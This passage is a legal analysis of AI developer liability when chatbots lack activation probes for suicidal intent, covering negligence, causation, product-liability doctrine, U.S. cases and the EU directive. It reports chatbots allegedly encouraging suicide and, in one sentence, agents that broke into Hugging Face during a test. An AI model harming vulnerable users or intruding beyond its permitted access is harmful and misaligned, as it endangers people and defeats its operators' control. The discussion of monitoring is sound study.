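Jaeger notes a debate among legal scholars over whether B includes only the defendant's own costs or also costs to society, such as these costs to users. Ignoring the costs to users would be odd, since a court could then require monitoring that harmed more people than it helped. But a judge might reasonably be suspicious of a company that raises privacy concerns only after being sued, particularly if it already uses the same conversations to train its models.

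It is also hard to compare a serious loss to a few people with a very small loss to everyone. The invented chatbot handles 36.5 billion conversations a year. If knowing that a probe was running made each conversation worth a fifth of a cent less to users, the total loss would be $73 million, enough to cancel the whole surplus. Under Hand's formula, that loss would be a reason to let about six people die. In *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, Atiq questions this way of adding up losses, noting that lawyers rarely explain why they compare sums when there are other ways to compare people's interests. Many jurors would probably refuse to let someone die to prevent billions of trivial annoyances.

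Ramakrishnan worries about the opposite mistake, that fear of liability will make models less useful to the many people who mean no harm. He suggests that judges may need to screen out more of these claims early. But he would not exclude them entirely, and one of his examples closely resembles the student's case. In that example, a user dies by suicide with the help of information from a model, and the developer had not installed readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress. Ramakrishnan thinks courts might make such a claim hard to win but should leave the family some real chance of compensation.

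### Would an alarm have prevented the injury?

Even if leaving the probe off was careless, the company is liable only for harm the probe would have prevented. Lawyers call this but-for causation, because the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness.

The *Anna C* case shows how precisely a court may apply this. Hand found that a bargee on board could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, since the two men adjusting the lines would have ignored his protests. But the bargee would have found the leak and called the tugs. The barge's owner could therefore recover in full for the collision damage but had to bear a third of the sinking damage.

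An activation monitor likewise has to do more than produce a high score. It must raise an alarm in time, someone or something must respond, and the response must prevent the injury. In the worked example, the chance that all of this happens in a conversation that would otherwise end in death is:

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.20 ≈ 17%

The probe is clearly worth its cost to society, but the same figures suggest that it probably would not have saved any particular person. This is a serious problem for plaintiffs, who must show a probability of causation above 50%. If courts relied only on these averages, the company could carelessly leave the probe off, about six people a year would die as a result, and none of their families could prove causation.

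The student can strengthen his case with evidence about himself. If the probe and the second check both flag his saved conversation, the only figure still in doubt is the 20%, which is an average over very different people. Unlike the families of users who died, he can testify about what he would have done. He might show that he had accepted help before, or that he was looking for a reason to stop. Jurors may discount what he says now, but his messages from those nights could support it.

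The proof he needs also depends on how he says the company should have responded. If he says it should have offered him a crisis line, he has to prove that he would have used it. If the chatbot encouraged him on the fourth night and an alarm on the third would have prevented that, the company controlled whether he received the encouragement, but he would still have to show that he would not have been harmed without it.

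The need for human review also makes it less certain that monitoring would have prevented the harm. Htin describes how people become less attentive when they supervise a system that rarely needs them, and tend to trust an automated judgment even when they see signs that it is wrong. In the worked example, twelve of every thirteen alarms that reach a reviewer are false. A tired reviewer could easily have dismissed the student's conversation as another false alarm.

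Ramakrishnan is more optimistic about proving causation. Weil argues in other work that the opacity of AI models will make it too hard to connect a developer's carelessness to an injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules when the carelessness itself makes proof difficult. For instance, if a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the customer would have heeded a proper warning. The student could ask for a similar presumption that he would have accepted an offer of help, though the response of a person in despair is harder to predict than that of a customer reading a warning label.

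In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Calabresi went further, reasoning that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury could infer that the negligence caused it. That argument fits the failure to use a probe quite well, because the only reason to use one is to prevent such injuries.

*Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962) is closer to a failure to rescue. A sailor fell overboard, and nobody noticed he was missing until more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain decided not to search. Nobody could show that a search would have found the man alive, but a federal appeals court still made the shipowner pay full damages. A plaintiff could argue that an AI company that never looked for users in danger should not benefit from doubt about whether looking would have saved them. The company would answer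 that a ship's captain has a special duty to his crew.

A court could also compensate the student for the chance he lost. Some American courts do this in medical cases, where a late diagnosis may reduce a patient's chance of recovery from, say, 40% to 20%. If the lack of an alarm deprived the student of a 20% chance of avoiding his injury, he might receive 20% of his damages. This would suit monitoring, whose benefit is measured as a probability, but courts have mostly limited the approach to medical cases, and a judge might not extend it to chatbots.

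### What can a replay prove?

The student's best evidence is probably the saved conversation. Engineers can run it through the same model again and record the probe's score at each point. Investigators usually can't repeat an accident this way, for example by rerunning a shipwreck with a working radio on board.

A replay can show that the probe would have raised an alarm, and roughly when. To run one, the engineers need everything the model received, including any hidden instructions from the company. They should also feed in the messages in their original order, so that the score for the third night doesn't depend on anything the student wrote on the fourth. Small numerical differences between computers could matter only if the score is close to the threshold.

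The replay can't show what would have happened after an alarm. An alarm on the third night should have changed the chatbot's reply, and the student might then have written something different or stopped writing. The rest of the saved conversation took place without any intervention, so a high score on the fourth night is weak evidence about what a working monitor would have achieved, although it would look dramatic in court.

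The choice of threshold matters just as much. An expert for either side who has seen the student's score can choose a threshold that favors that side. A fair test would use a threshold that the company could have justified before the injury, and apply it to a large sample of ordinary conversations from the same week. If it flags the student and only one harmless conversation in a thousand, the result helps his case, but if it flags one in ten, the company probably could not have acted on the alarm. The engineers should also check that nobody has retrained the probe since the injury, particularly on the student's own messages.

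Hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, can make even a fair replay misleading to people who already know the outcome. Htin thinks the problem is especially bad with AI because experts often can't reconstruct why a model failed, whereas they could explain why a bolt broke. Judges and jurors may then infer from the accident alone that somebody failed to take a precaution. Probes could reduce this problem a little by recording what was detectable, but a score of 0.97 beside the words "third night" could also make the injury seem inevitable.

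One remedy would be to hide the outcome. The company could mix the student's conversation with a thousand others the system had flagged and ask trained reviewers, who don't know which user was injured, what they would do about each. If most of them would have acted on his, the replay becomes much stronger evidence. If they would have passed over it, the alarm probably would not have helped him. A plaintiff could have his own reviewers do the same test if the court found a way to protect the other users' privacy.

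### Experts and obvious malfunctions

Jurors will need an expert to explain this. In federal court, the judge first decides whether the expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear the testimony. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges have considered whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. A probe with published error rates should do fairly well, as long as the tests involved the same kind of danger as the case.

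A plaintiff may have more trouble finding the expert than satisfying the judge. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the large developers founded many of the leading independent organisations that test AI models, and may still have shares in the developers and friends who work there. These organisations also depend on the developers for access to the models. Academics, too, have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. A plaintiff may therefore obtain the company's documents but find no one able and willing to explain them.

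Partly for this reason, he proposes that some plaintiffs should not need expert evidence of carelessness. If a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by urging a user to kill himself or by confirming the delusions of someone who is obviously psychotic, that alone should let a jury find the developer negligent. He suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be a crime or a serious intentional wrong if a person did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety.

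Ramakrishnan's proposal resembles an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless, even without evidence of exactly how. In the proposal's milder version, the jury may draw the same inference about a developer but doesn't have to. In a stronger version, the developer loses unless it proves that it took reasonable care. Courts have not adopted either version for AI, and the plaintiff would still have to prove causation under both.

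One objection is that lawyers would stop investigating how companies make safety decisions if they could win without doing so. Ramakrishnan thinks they would still have good reasons to investigate, because juries award more when a company has behaved badly. He points to the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to do it and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

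Under the proposal, the plaintiff in these cases would no longer have to identify a probe, find an expert and show that the probe was worth its cost. A developer that wanted to persuade the jury it had been careful would have to explain what it had done to catch such behaviour, and would find it awkward to explain why it had left a probe unused. But if the student's chatbot merely answered each message politely and missed what he meant, a judge might well see no malfunction. The student would then have to prove that a careful company would have used the probe, which would include showing that it was worth its cost.

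## Is an AI model without internal monitoring a defective product?

The student might avoid some of that proof by suing under product liability law. He would argue that the chatbot's design was defective because it lacked a working probe, and in some states the company would then have to justify the design. But he can bring this claim only if the chatbot counts as a product.

### Is a chatbot a product?

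American courts developed product liability for physical goods, such as cars and ladders. The lawyers Berbari and Laws explain that courts traditionally treated software and apps as services or information because they are intangible. Information is especially hard to sue over. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they consulted an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate poisonous ones. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It contrasted them with aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass and which other courts had accepted as products. It also suggested that software that fails to do its job might count as a product.

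A chatbot resembles both the compass and the encyclopedia, since it is working software that usually does its harm through words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over a teenager's suicide, that the Character.AI app was a product insofar as the mother's claims arose from defects in the app, but not insofar as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The mother complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, did not let users exclude indecent content and gave its characters human mannerisms, and Conway treated these as complaints about design. The mother also objected to what the characters had said about sex and suicide, which was closer to expression. Conway accepted that these conversations may have finally harmed the boy, but reasoned that the alleged design defects had made them possible.

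The lack of a probe fits fairly easily among the design complaints. A probe, like an age check, is software that the company could have added, and a plaintiff can describe its absence without objecting to any particular sentence the chatbot wrote. The company would reply that a probe for suicidal intent matters only because it would have changed what the chatbot said. That reply probably fails under Conway's reasoning, at least at the start of a case.

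The companies also argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the companies had compared their characters to those in video games without explaining why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. The free-speech group FIRE called her analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The First Amendment argument could well succeed before another judge, particularly against a claim that a probe should have blocked replies on a certain subject.

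*Garcia* is also a weak precedent because Conway decided only whether the case could continue, and had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. In July 2025 she refused to certify an immediate appeal, according to the National Law Review, and the case settled in January 2026, before any trial. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories of this kind may give plaintiffs false hope.

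Other courts disagree about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 ruling by a Missouri appeal court that the ride-hailing app Lyft is a product, and a decision by a federal judge in California to treat particular features of social media platforms as products. A California state judge held in 2023 that social media platforms are not products, but let the negligence claims against them continue. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, interprets *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending their focus on design from social media to chatbots.

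The California disagreement matters because many of the suits against OpenAI are in that state's courts. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that a group of them, including the Raine family's, be coordinated in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The title doesn't mean that he has found ChatGPT to be a product. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he was deciding whether the suit overlapped too much with the state proceedings.

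OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. No ruling from 2026 appears to have settled the question for ChatGPT. The families in the California cases are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to the summary of KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

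Congress could settle the question by statute. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* describes it as creating a new federal right to sue. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), defines AI systems as products, covers injuries that happened before it became law, and stops companies from using their terms of service to make users waive their rights under it. But PRIA's legislation tracker, *AI LEAD Act*, showed no votes and only three cosponsors in late August 2026. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan proposed another bill in October 2026, the CLAIM Act,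 which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

### What does an ordinary user expect?

If the chatbot is a product, the student still has to show that its design was defective. American courts use two main tests for this, and some states let plaintiffs use either. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raine family makes this argument about ChatGPT.

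The test is about how safely users expect a product to perform, so it can apply even though hardly any chatbot users have heard of an activation probe and they can't be said to expect one. A driver can likewise expect a car to stop without knowing what is in the brake lines. Most people surely expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide, and a plaintiff whose chatbot did so could try to win under this test without mentioning probes.

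The student's case is harder, because his chatbot may only have missed his hints. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver hurt her ankles when a wheel broke loose in a collision and crushed the floor of her car. The California Supreme Court held that jurors should use the consumer-expectations test only when they know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. Ordinary drivers don't know how a car's frame should behave in every kind of crash, and ordinary users probably have no clear idea how much despair a chatbot should infer from a remark about giving things away. But people may come to expect chatbots to catch such remarks as the technology improves.

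*Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, published in The ALI Adviser, points out one advantage of the consumer-expectations test in AI cases. The *Restatement (Third)* on product liability defines a malfunction as a departure from the product's intended design. That definition covers a toaster that catches fire because it was miswired. But a chatbot that urges a user to kill himself may be running exactly the weights the company released, so it doesn't depart from its design, even though it obviously isn't behaving as users expect. Plaintiffs in Florida can still use the consumer-expectations test because the state's highest court kept it in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015).

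A test based on users' expectations may do little for people who never used the chatbot. Ramakrishnan cites *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a suit by victims of a bomb made from fertilizer. A federal appeals court dismissed their claim because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. A judge who followed that approach could ask whether ChatGPT was less safe than the gunman in the Florida shooting expected, which would be a strange way to decide what OpenAI owed his victims. Other courts might ask how safe the public was entitled to expect ChatGPT to be.

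### Weighing the design's risks against its benefits

Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, taking safer designs into account. The reasoning resembles the Hand formula, but the test applies to the product, and what each side must prove may differ.

California is unusually favourable to plaintiffs. Under the jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, the student would have to prove that the company made or supplied the chatbot, that he was harmed, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The company would then lose unless it proved that the benefits of its design outweighed the risks. Jurors would consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much it would have cost, and what other disadvantages it would have had.

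In California, uncertainty about how well a probe for suicidal intent works in real conversations would hurt the company, because it would have to produce the test results and is the party most likely to have them. But the student would still have to connect the missing probe to his injury, so doubts about whether an alarm would have helped him would remain.

Many other states put the burden on plaintiffs. The *Restatement (Third)* requires them to show a reasonable alternative design, which is a safer design that the maker could have adopted and without which the product was not reasonably safe. The AI LEAD Act would impose the same requirement on claims under it, except where a design is "manifestly unreasonable". The bill would also let a court infer a defect from the accident itself if defects ordinarily cause accidents of that kind. For Californians, the federal claim could be harder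 to prove than the existing state one. They could presumably still sue under California law, because the bill would displace state law only where the two conflict and would allow states to provide stronger protections.

### Is "the same model plus a probe" a reasonable alternative?

The obvious alternative design is the same chatbot with a probe attached. This design appeals to plaintiffs because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. An expert can tell jurors which activations the probe reads, what its threshold is, and what the software does when a score exceeds it. The expert doesn't have to persuade them that the company could have trained a model with better judgment, a claim that would be very hard to test.

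The student's alternative design has to include that response, such as switching the chatbot to a crisis protocol, and he would do better to propose an automatic one. If the design relies on employees to read flagged conversations, the company can object that he is criticising its staffing rather than the chatbot's design.

The *Restatement (Third)* doesn't require a working prototype if a qualified expert can show that the maker could practically have adopted the design when it sold the product. The student has better evidence than a prototype because the company had already trained the probe. A plaintiff suing a company that had never built a probe could point to the cyber probes in Gemini, but his expert would still need tests on conversations about suicide.

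Under the *Restatement*, an alternative design that would have prevented the plaintiff's injury is still not reasonable if it introduces other dangers that are equally great or greater. A probe that would have saved the student could fail on this ground if it also made the chatbot refuse to talk to thousands of grieving or frightened people, but it probably wouldn't fail if it only added a crisis number to the reply.

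The company might also argue that the student is describing a different product. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a federal appeals court refused to judge a Volkswagen van, whose driver sat close to the front, by the crash protection of an ordinary car with a long bonnet. People bought the van for the space inside. An AI company could similarly say that its customers want a private chatbot that doesn't assess their state of mind. But most conversations would look the same with a probe running, and a company that already screens messages for phrases can hardly claim that it sells an unmonitored service.

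It is harder to decide which date a court should use when it judges a chatbot's design. A saw leaves the factory once, so a court can ask what design was available on that day. The company that ran the student's chatbot kept it on its own servers and could change it at any time. If the company launched the model in January, trained the probe in March and failed to help the student in June, it would argue that no probe existed when it released the product. The student would argue that the company supplied the product anew each night. American courts have rarely had to choose between these views. The AI LEAD Act refers to "the time of sale or distribution" but doesn't specify how that applies to a continuous service. The date is clearer for downloadable weights, because the developer gives up control of them on the day it publishes them.

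### Saws, buses and automatic brakes

Plaintiffs have often sued manufacturers for leaving out a safety device. The closest comparison to a probe may be SawStop, a brake for table saws. It sends a small electrical signal through the blade, detects the change when skin touches the metal, and stops the blade within milliseconds. Its inventor, Stephen Gass, demonstrated it to the toolmaker Ryobi, and they negotiated over a licence but did not complete a deal.

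Carlos Osorio later injured his hand badly on a Ryobi saw that had no such brake. A jury awarded him $1.5 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict under Massachusetts law in *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011). The defendant argued that Osorio's theory would make every table saw without the brake defective, and that the brake would make a cheap, light saw heavier and much more expensive. The court replied that the case concerned one model of saw, and that the jury could balance the extra cost and weight against the injuries the brake would prevent.

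Gass held patents on the brake, so Ryobi could not have copied it without a licence. Osorio could answer that Gass was willing to license it, although manufacturers could still count the licence fee as part of the cost of the safer design. Patents should be less of an obstacle for a basic probe, since researchers have published the method and free software can run it. The student's company needed nobody's permission to use the probe it had built. But a small company might reasonably complain if the only probe good enough belonged to a competitor that refused to share it.

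The price argument is also weaker for a probe than for a brake, because every saw needs its own brake, while a company can run the same probe on millions of conversations at little extra cost. The saw's brake is more reliable, though. Very wet wood can trigger SawStop by mistake, but flesh and dry wood conduct electricity so differently that ambiguous readings are rare. A probe has to distinguish sadness from suicidal intent, and the line between them is much less clear.

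In *Stollings v. Ryobi Technologies* (2013), another saw case, a jury found for the toolmaker, but a federal appeals court ordered a new trial, partly because the trial judge had excluded an economist's testimony. The judge doubted the estimate it relied on, that automatic brakes were 90% effective. The appeals court thought the jury should decide whether to believe the estimate. An AI company's lawyers would certainly attack a plaintiff's figure for a probe's recall, and under this approach they would often have to do so in front of the jury.

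A manufacturer may avoid liability if it offers a safety device and an informed customer declines it. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a reversing school bus hit a driver in a bus company's yard. The manufacturer had offered a reversing alarm, but the bus company did not want the noise near its neighbours' homes. New York's highest court held that the bus was not defective without the alarm, because the buyer knew the product well, could use it safely without the device and was in the best position to weigh the risk. A developer that offers a probe to the maker of a counselling app could rely on this case if the app's maker declined it, but it could not claim that the student had any choice.

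Suits over automatic emergency braking, which stops a vehicle when its sensors detect an imminent collision, have produced mixed results. In *Butler v. Daimler Trucks North America* (2023), families of people killed by a truck argued that it should have had such a system. They lost when the trial judge excluded important expert testimony, and a federal appeals court upheld the judgment. In *Varela v. FCA US* (2022), the Arizona Supreme Court let a mother sue the maker of a Jeep that had run into her car and killed her four-year-old daughter. The maker sold automatic braking as an option on that model. The court rejected the maker's argument that a state court could not require the system because federal regulators had chosen not to.

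### When federal rules block the claim

A state injury claim may fail if it conflicts with federal law, even when no statute mentions such claims. Lawyers call this defence preemption. Two U.S. Supreme Court decisions about cars show that the outcome depends heavily on why a regulator left a choice open.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a 1987 Honda argued that the car should have had an airbag. Federal rules for that year required some cars to have automatic restraints but let manufacturers choose between airbags and other devices. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the rules barred her claim. The regulator had wanted a mix of devices introduced gradually, so that manufacturers could learn which worked best and the public would accept them. Letting juries require airbags would have defeated that plan.

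*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) also involved a choice, between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for certain rear seats. A passenger wearing only a lap belt had died, and the court let her family's claim continue because the regulator had no comparable reason for preserving the choice. The regulator had mainly doubted that shoulder belts in those seats were worth their cost at the time. The Arizona court reasoned similarly in *Varela*, finding that regulators had not adopted a policy that the mother's claim would obstruct.

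A decision not to regulate usually leaves even more room for a claim. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman fell from a motorboat and the propeller killed her. The Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and declined to require them, but the Supreme Court allowed her husband to sue over the missing guard.

No federal rule currently gives AI developers a choice among kinds of monitoring, so an AI company has little basis for this defence. Suppose an agency later required developers to use either probes or text monitors. If the agency wanted different companies to try different methods, a suit over a missing probe might fail as the claim in *Geier* did. If it allowed text monitors only because probes were expensive at the time, *Williamson* would favour the plaintiff.

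Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, recommends another approach, based on the law of medical devices. Manufacturers of devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's full review have broad protection from state claims, while those whose devices entered the market through a lighter process do not. Under her proposed refinement, described in The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, a court would ask whether the plaintiff has raised information about a risk that the agency did not consider when it approved the device. Under a similar system for AI, a company whose model had passed a thorough federal review could use the approval as a defense, but not against claims about a danger that its own probes had revealed afterwards.

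### The European Union's new directive

European Union legislation expressly treats software as a product. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces product liability rules from 1985, covers software whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and its preamble mentions AI systems. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date.

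The directive doesn't treat information as a product, and it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Under the old rules, the EU's highest court held in *Krone* (2021) that printing a bad health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The tip had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company might cite that case, but a program that generates advice is harder to separate from the advice than paper is from the words printed on it.

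Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, injury, and certain damage to property or data. Injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health, so a European student left with a psychiatric illness but no physical injury could sue where an American student might not be able to. A company whose systems an AI agent had broken into would need another legal basis for its claim.

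A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, how people can be expected to use it, its ability to continue learning, any relevant safety rules and the particular needs of its intended users. The list doesn't mention probes, but they could be relevant to several of these factors. For example, given its users' needs, a chatbot for teenagers in distress should presumably be better at detecting distress than one that writes computer code.

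The directive also deals with timing better than American law does. If a manufacturer keeps control of a product after selling it, for example by supplying updates, the court considers the safety people could expect when that control ended. A company running a chatbot on its own servers keeps control of it, so it could not dismiss a probe merely because it trained the probe after launching the model. However, a product isn't defective only because a better one exists, so a competitor's probe would not by itself prove that the company's model is defective.

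The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but if he makes a plausible case, the directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. In the student's case that could include the probe, its test results and his scores. American plaintiffs can already demand such documents, but in many European countries this would be a considerable change.

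The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or its link to the injury, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and it has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

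The most useful of these for the student is probably the one for complex cases. If an expert could show that a probe existed, that it flagged the student's conversation and that a simple response was available, a court might presume the rest. A company with good records of how its chatbot handled such conversations would be much better placed to reply.

The new rules won't apply to everyone at once. A chatbot that was already on the market before the cut-off stays under the old directive, which never mentioned software clearly, unless the company later changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product. Developers replace their models so often that this gap should close quickly. National delays could be more of a problem. A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on a private company, so if a country misses the deadline, its courts can only interpret their existing law in line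 with the directive as far as its wording allows. A claimant therefore has to check the law of the country where he sues. (The directive doesn't bind England, whose Consumer Protection Act dates from 1987 and leaves the position of downloaded software uncertain.)

### Would negligence work better?

Ramakrishnan thinks American courts should rely mainly on negligence for AI, and some of his best examples involve monitoring. Product liability covers only products that a company has sold or distributed. If a thief steals a dangerous model that its developer stored badly, or an agent that a developer uses only inside its own business hurts an outsider, there has been no sale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a product liability claim based on their lack of a probe would face this objection even if Hugging Face had suffered the kind of damage that product liability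 covers.

He also thinks that the word "design" distracts jurors. Developers find a model's weights by automated search rather than writing them, and many failures come from poor testing or from employees who didn't watch how people were using the model. Reasonable care may involve a trade-off between software and human oversight, since a company with an excellent automatic detector may need fewer reviewers. A jury in a negligence case can consider both together, while an instruction about alternative designs draws its attention to the software alone.

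Ramakrishnan's most relevant example is a separate AI model that reviews the output of all a developer's other models but never sends anything back to them. He thinks it would be a stretch to call this monitor part of the product that customers bought if it missed a cyberattack. The developer's liability would then depend on how the monitor was connected to its other models, which seems a poor basis for deciding a victim's case.

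A probe is easier to fit into product liability than Ramakrishnan's separate monitor. A probe that reads the chatbot's own activations and can stop the answer looks like a component of the chatbot, much as a brake is part of a saw. A probe that only sends scores to a security team is closer to Ramakrishnan's monitor. A plaintiff who wants to use product liability therefore has another reason to propose a probe that acts automatically.

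Defenders of product liability think it can handle more than its critics allow. Choi, for example, complained that it makes courts look at the finished system and neglect the people who built it. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, Sharkey answers that a plaintiff can use developers' choices as evidence of a defect, including how they cleaned their data and tested their models. According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, she calls AI a product because companies distribute it to a mass market and it could cause widespread harm, the same concerns that led courts to create product liability. *Untangling AI Liability*, which she wrote with Kenneth Abraham, argues in its abstract on LexBlog that courts can get around the opacity of AI by using familiar standards, including the test for defective design.

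Sharkey's position seems strong for a chatbot that a company sells to the public. Courts have judged omissions like a missing probe for decades in cases about saws and cars, and California's rule on the burden of proof gives an injured user a real advantage. Ramakrishnan's objections are stronger when the harm comes from an agent that no customer bought, or when the alleged failure is that nobody read the alarms. He doesn't reject product liability entirely, and says he is open to a strict version for extreme behaviour, such as a model that confirms a user's obvious delusions.

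Most plaintiffs would plead both claims, but Ramakrishnan uses *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998) to illustrate a risk of doing so. In that case, a California appeal court held that a jury could not find a car's design free of defects and also find that General Motors had designed it negligently. Jurors who decided that the student's chatbot was acceptable without a probe could therefore defeat both of his claims. His lawyers would be wise to base the negligence claim partly on something other than design, such as the company's decision to leave a finished probe unused for months while its staff knew that people in crisis were writing to the chatbot.

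## Can a developer argue that the technology was not ready?

A company can answer either claim by arguing that no usable probe existed when it supplied the model. Lawyers call this a state-of-the-art argument. Its success depends on how the court defines "state of the art" and, in Europe, on whether the company was unable to discover the danger or only unable to fix it.

### What does "state of the art" mean?

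The law professor Ausness writes in *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!* (2012) that courts have used "state of the art" to mean an industry's ordinary practice, the standards of independent bodies, government rules, or the technology that a manufacturer could feasibly have used at the time. The phrase can also mean the most advanced knowledge anywhere, whether or not anyone has built a product with it.

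Whether a chatbot with no probe for suicidal intent was "state of the art" depends on what the phrase means. If it means ordinary practice, the chatbot probably was, since no company is publicly known to run such a probe. If it means the most advanced knowledge, the chatbot was not, because researchers have published probes that detect posts about self-harm. If it means what was feasible, the answer depends on whether the company could have run a reliable probe at a reasonable cost. Ausness finds that many American courts now focus on feasibility in design cases.

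*Hillrichs v. Avco Corp.* (1994) shows why the distinction between industry custom and the state of the art matters. A man caught his hand in the rollers of a twenty-year-old corn picker that had no emergency stop. The manufacturer pointed out that no corn picker on the market had one. The man answered that a stop would have cost less than $50 when the company built the machine, and that printing presses, which also use rollers, already had them. Iowa's highest court drew that distinction and upheld a judgment for the extra injuries he suffered because he could not stop the machine sooner.

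The student could point to existing cyber probes as evidence that the technology was ready, much as one might point to emergency stops already used on printing presses. However, unlike an emergency stop, a probe has to be retrained for each new danger.

### The boat without a kill switch

In May 1973, Samuel Bailey's bass boat hit a partly submerged tree stump in Texas and threw him into the water. The motor kept running, the boat circled back, and the propeller killed him, though it may have struck him when he first fell out. His family sued Boatland, the dealer that had assembled and sold the boat that March. They argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor if the driver falls out. A simple version uses a cord between the driver and the ignition key.

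In *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* (1980), the Texas Supreme Court recounted good evidence on both sides about whether a kill switch was feasible. Racing boats had used homemade versions for thirty years. The inventor George Horton began work on his "Quick Kill" in November 1972 and testified that it needed no technical breakthrough. But he kept the idea to himself until he obtained a patent in 1974, and he knew of no competing product until that August. Boatland's president said he first heard of kill switches in the spring of 1973 and began selling them a year later. The jury did not find the boat defective.

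An appeal court ordered a new trial because it thought the evidence about availability concerned only how careful Boatland had been, which was irrelevant to strict liability. The Texas Supreme Court restored the verdict. It defined the state of the art as the scientific knowledge, economic feasibility and practicalities of implementation when the product was made, and distinguished this from custom. Boatland did not have to prove that a kill switch was impossible. The majority treated feasibility as a matter of degree, and noted that a device may exist before manufacturers have had time to adopt it.

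Justice Campbell dissented because he thought the state of the art meant what the industry knew, and the industry had known for seventy years how to break an electrical circuit. Willis Hudson, who manufactured the boat, had testified that he could have made a kill switch himself but had not thought of it. Campbell therefore considered Boatland's state-of-the-art argument an appeal to industry practice. He also objected that the majority had let a dealer escape liability because the dealer couldn't buy a part that the manufacturer could easily have made.

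Ausness thinks the majority was right about Boatland, because a dealer could probably only wait for someone to sell it a switch. A deployer that rents a closed model is in a similar position, but a developer is more like Hudson. The company in the student's case has an even weaker excuse than Hudson, because it had thought of the device and built one.

The developer's best argument is the majority's point about time. It could say that it was still choosing a threshold and deciding how to respond to alarms when the student was injured. A jury would want to know what the company had done in the months since it trained the probe. Records of regular testing would make the argument credible, but if nobody had worked on the probe since the researchers finished it, the delay would look like neglect.

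### Does the argument defeat the claim?

In *Boatland*, a 1980 Texas case, the majority said that evidence about the state of the art helps a jury decide whether a product is defective but is not a defence in itself. The *Restatement (Third)* takes a similar approach. If the maker shows that nobody in the industry used the plaintiff's alternative design, the plaintiff's case may be much harder to prove, but it doesn't necessarily fail.

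Some state legislatures have gone further. Arizona gives a manufacturer a complete defence to a design claim if it proves that its design conformed to the state of the art when it first sold the product. The statute defines the state of the art as knowledge that existed and was reasonably feasible to use. Nebraska also provides a complete defence, and defines the state of the art as the best technology reasonably available at the time. An AI company could not meet Nebraska's definition just by showing that its competitors had no probes either.

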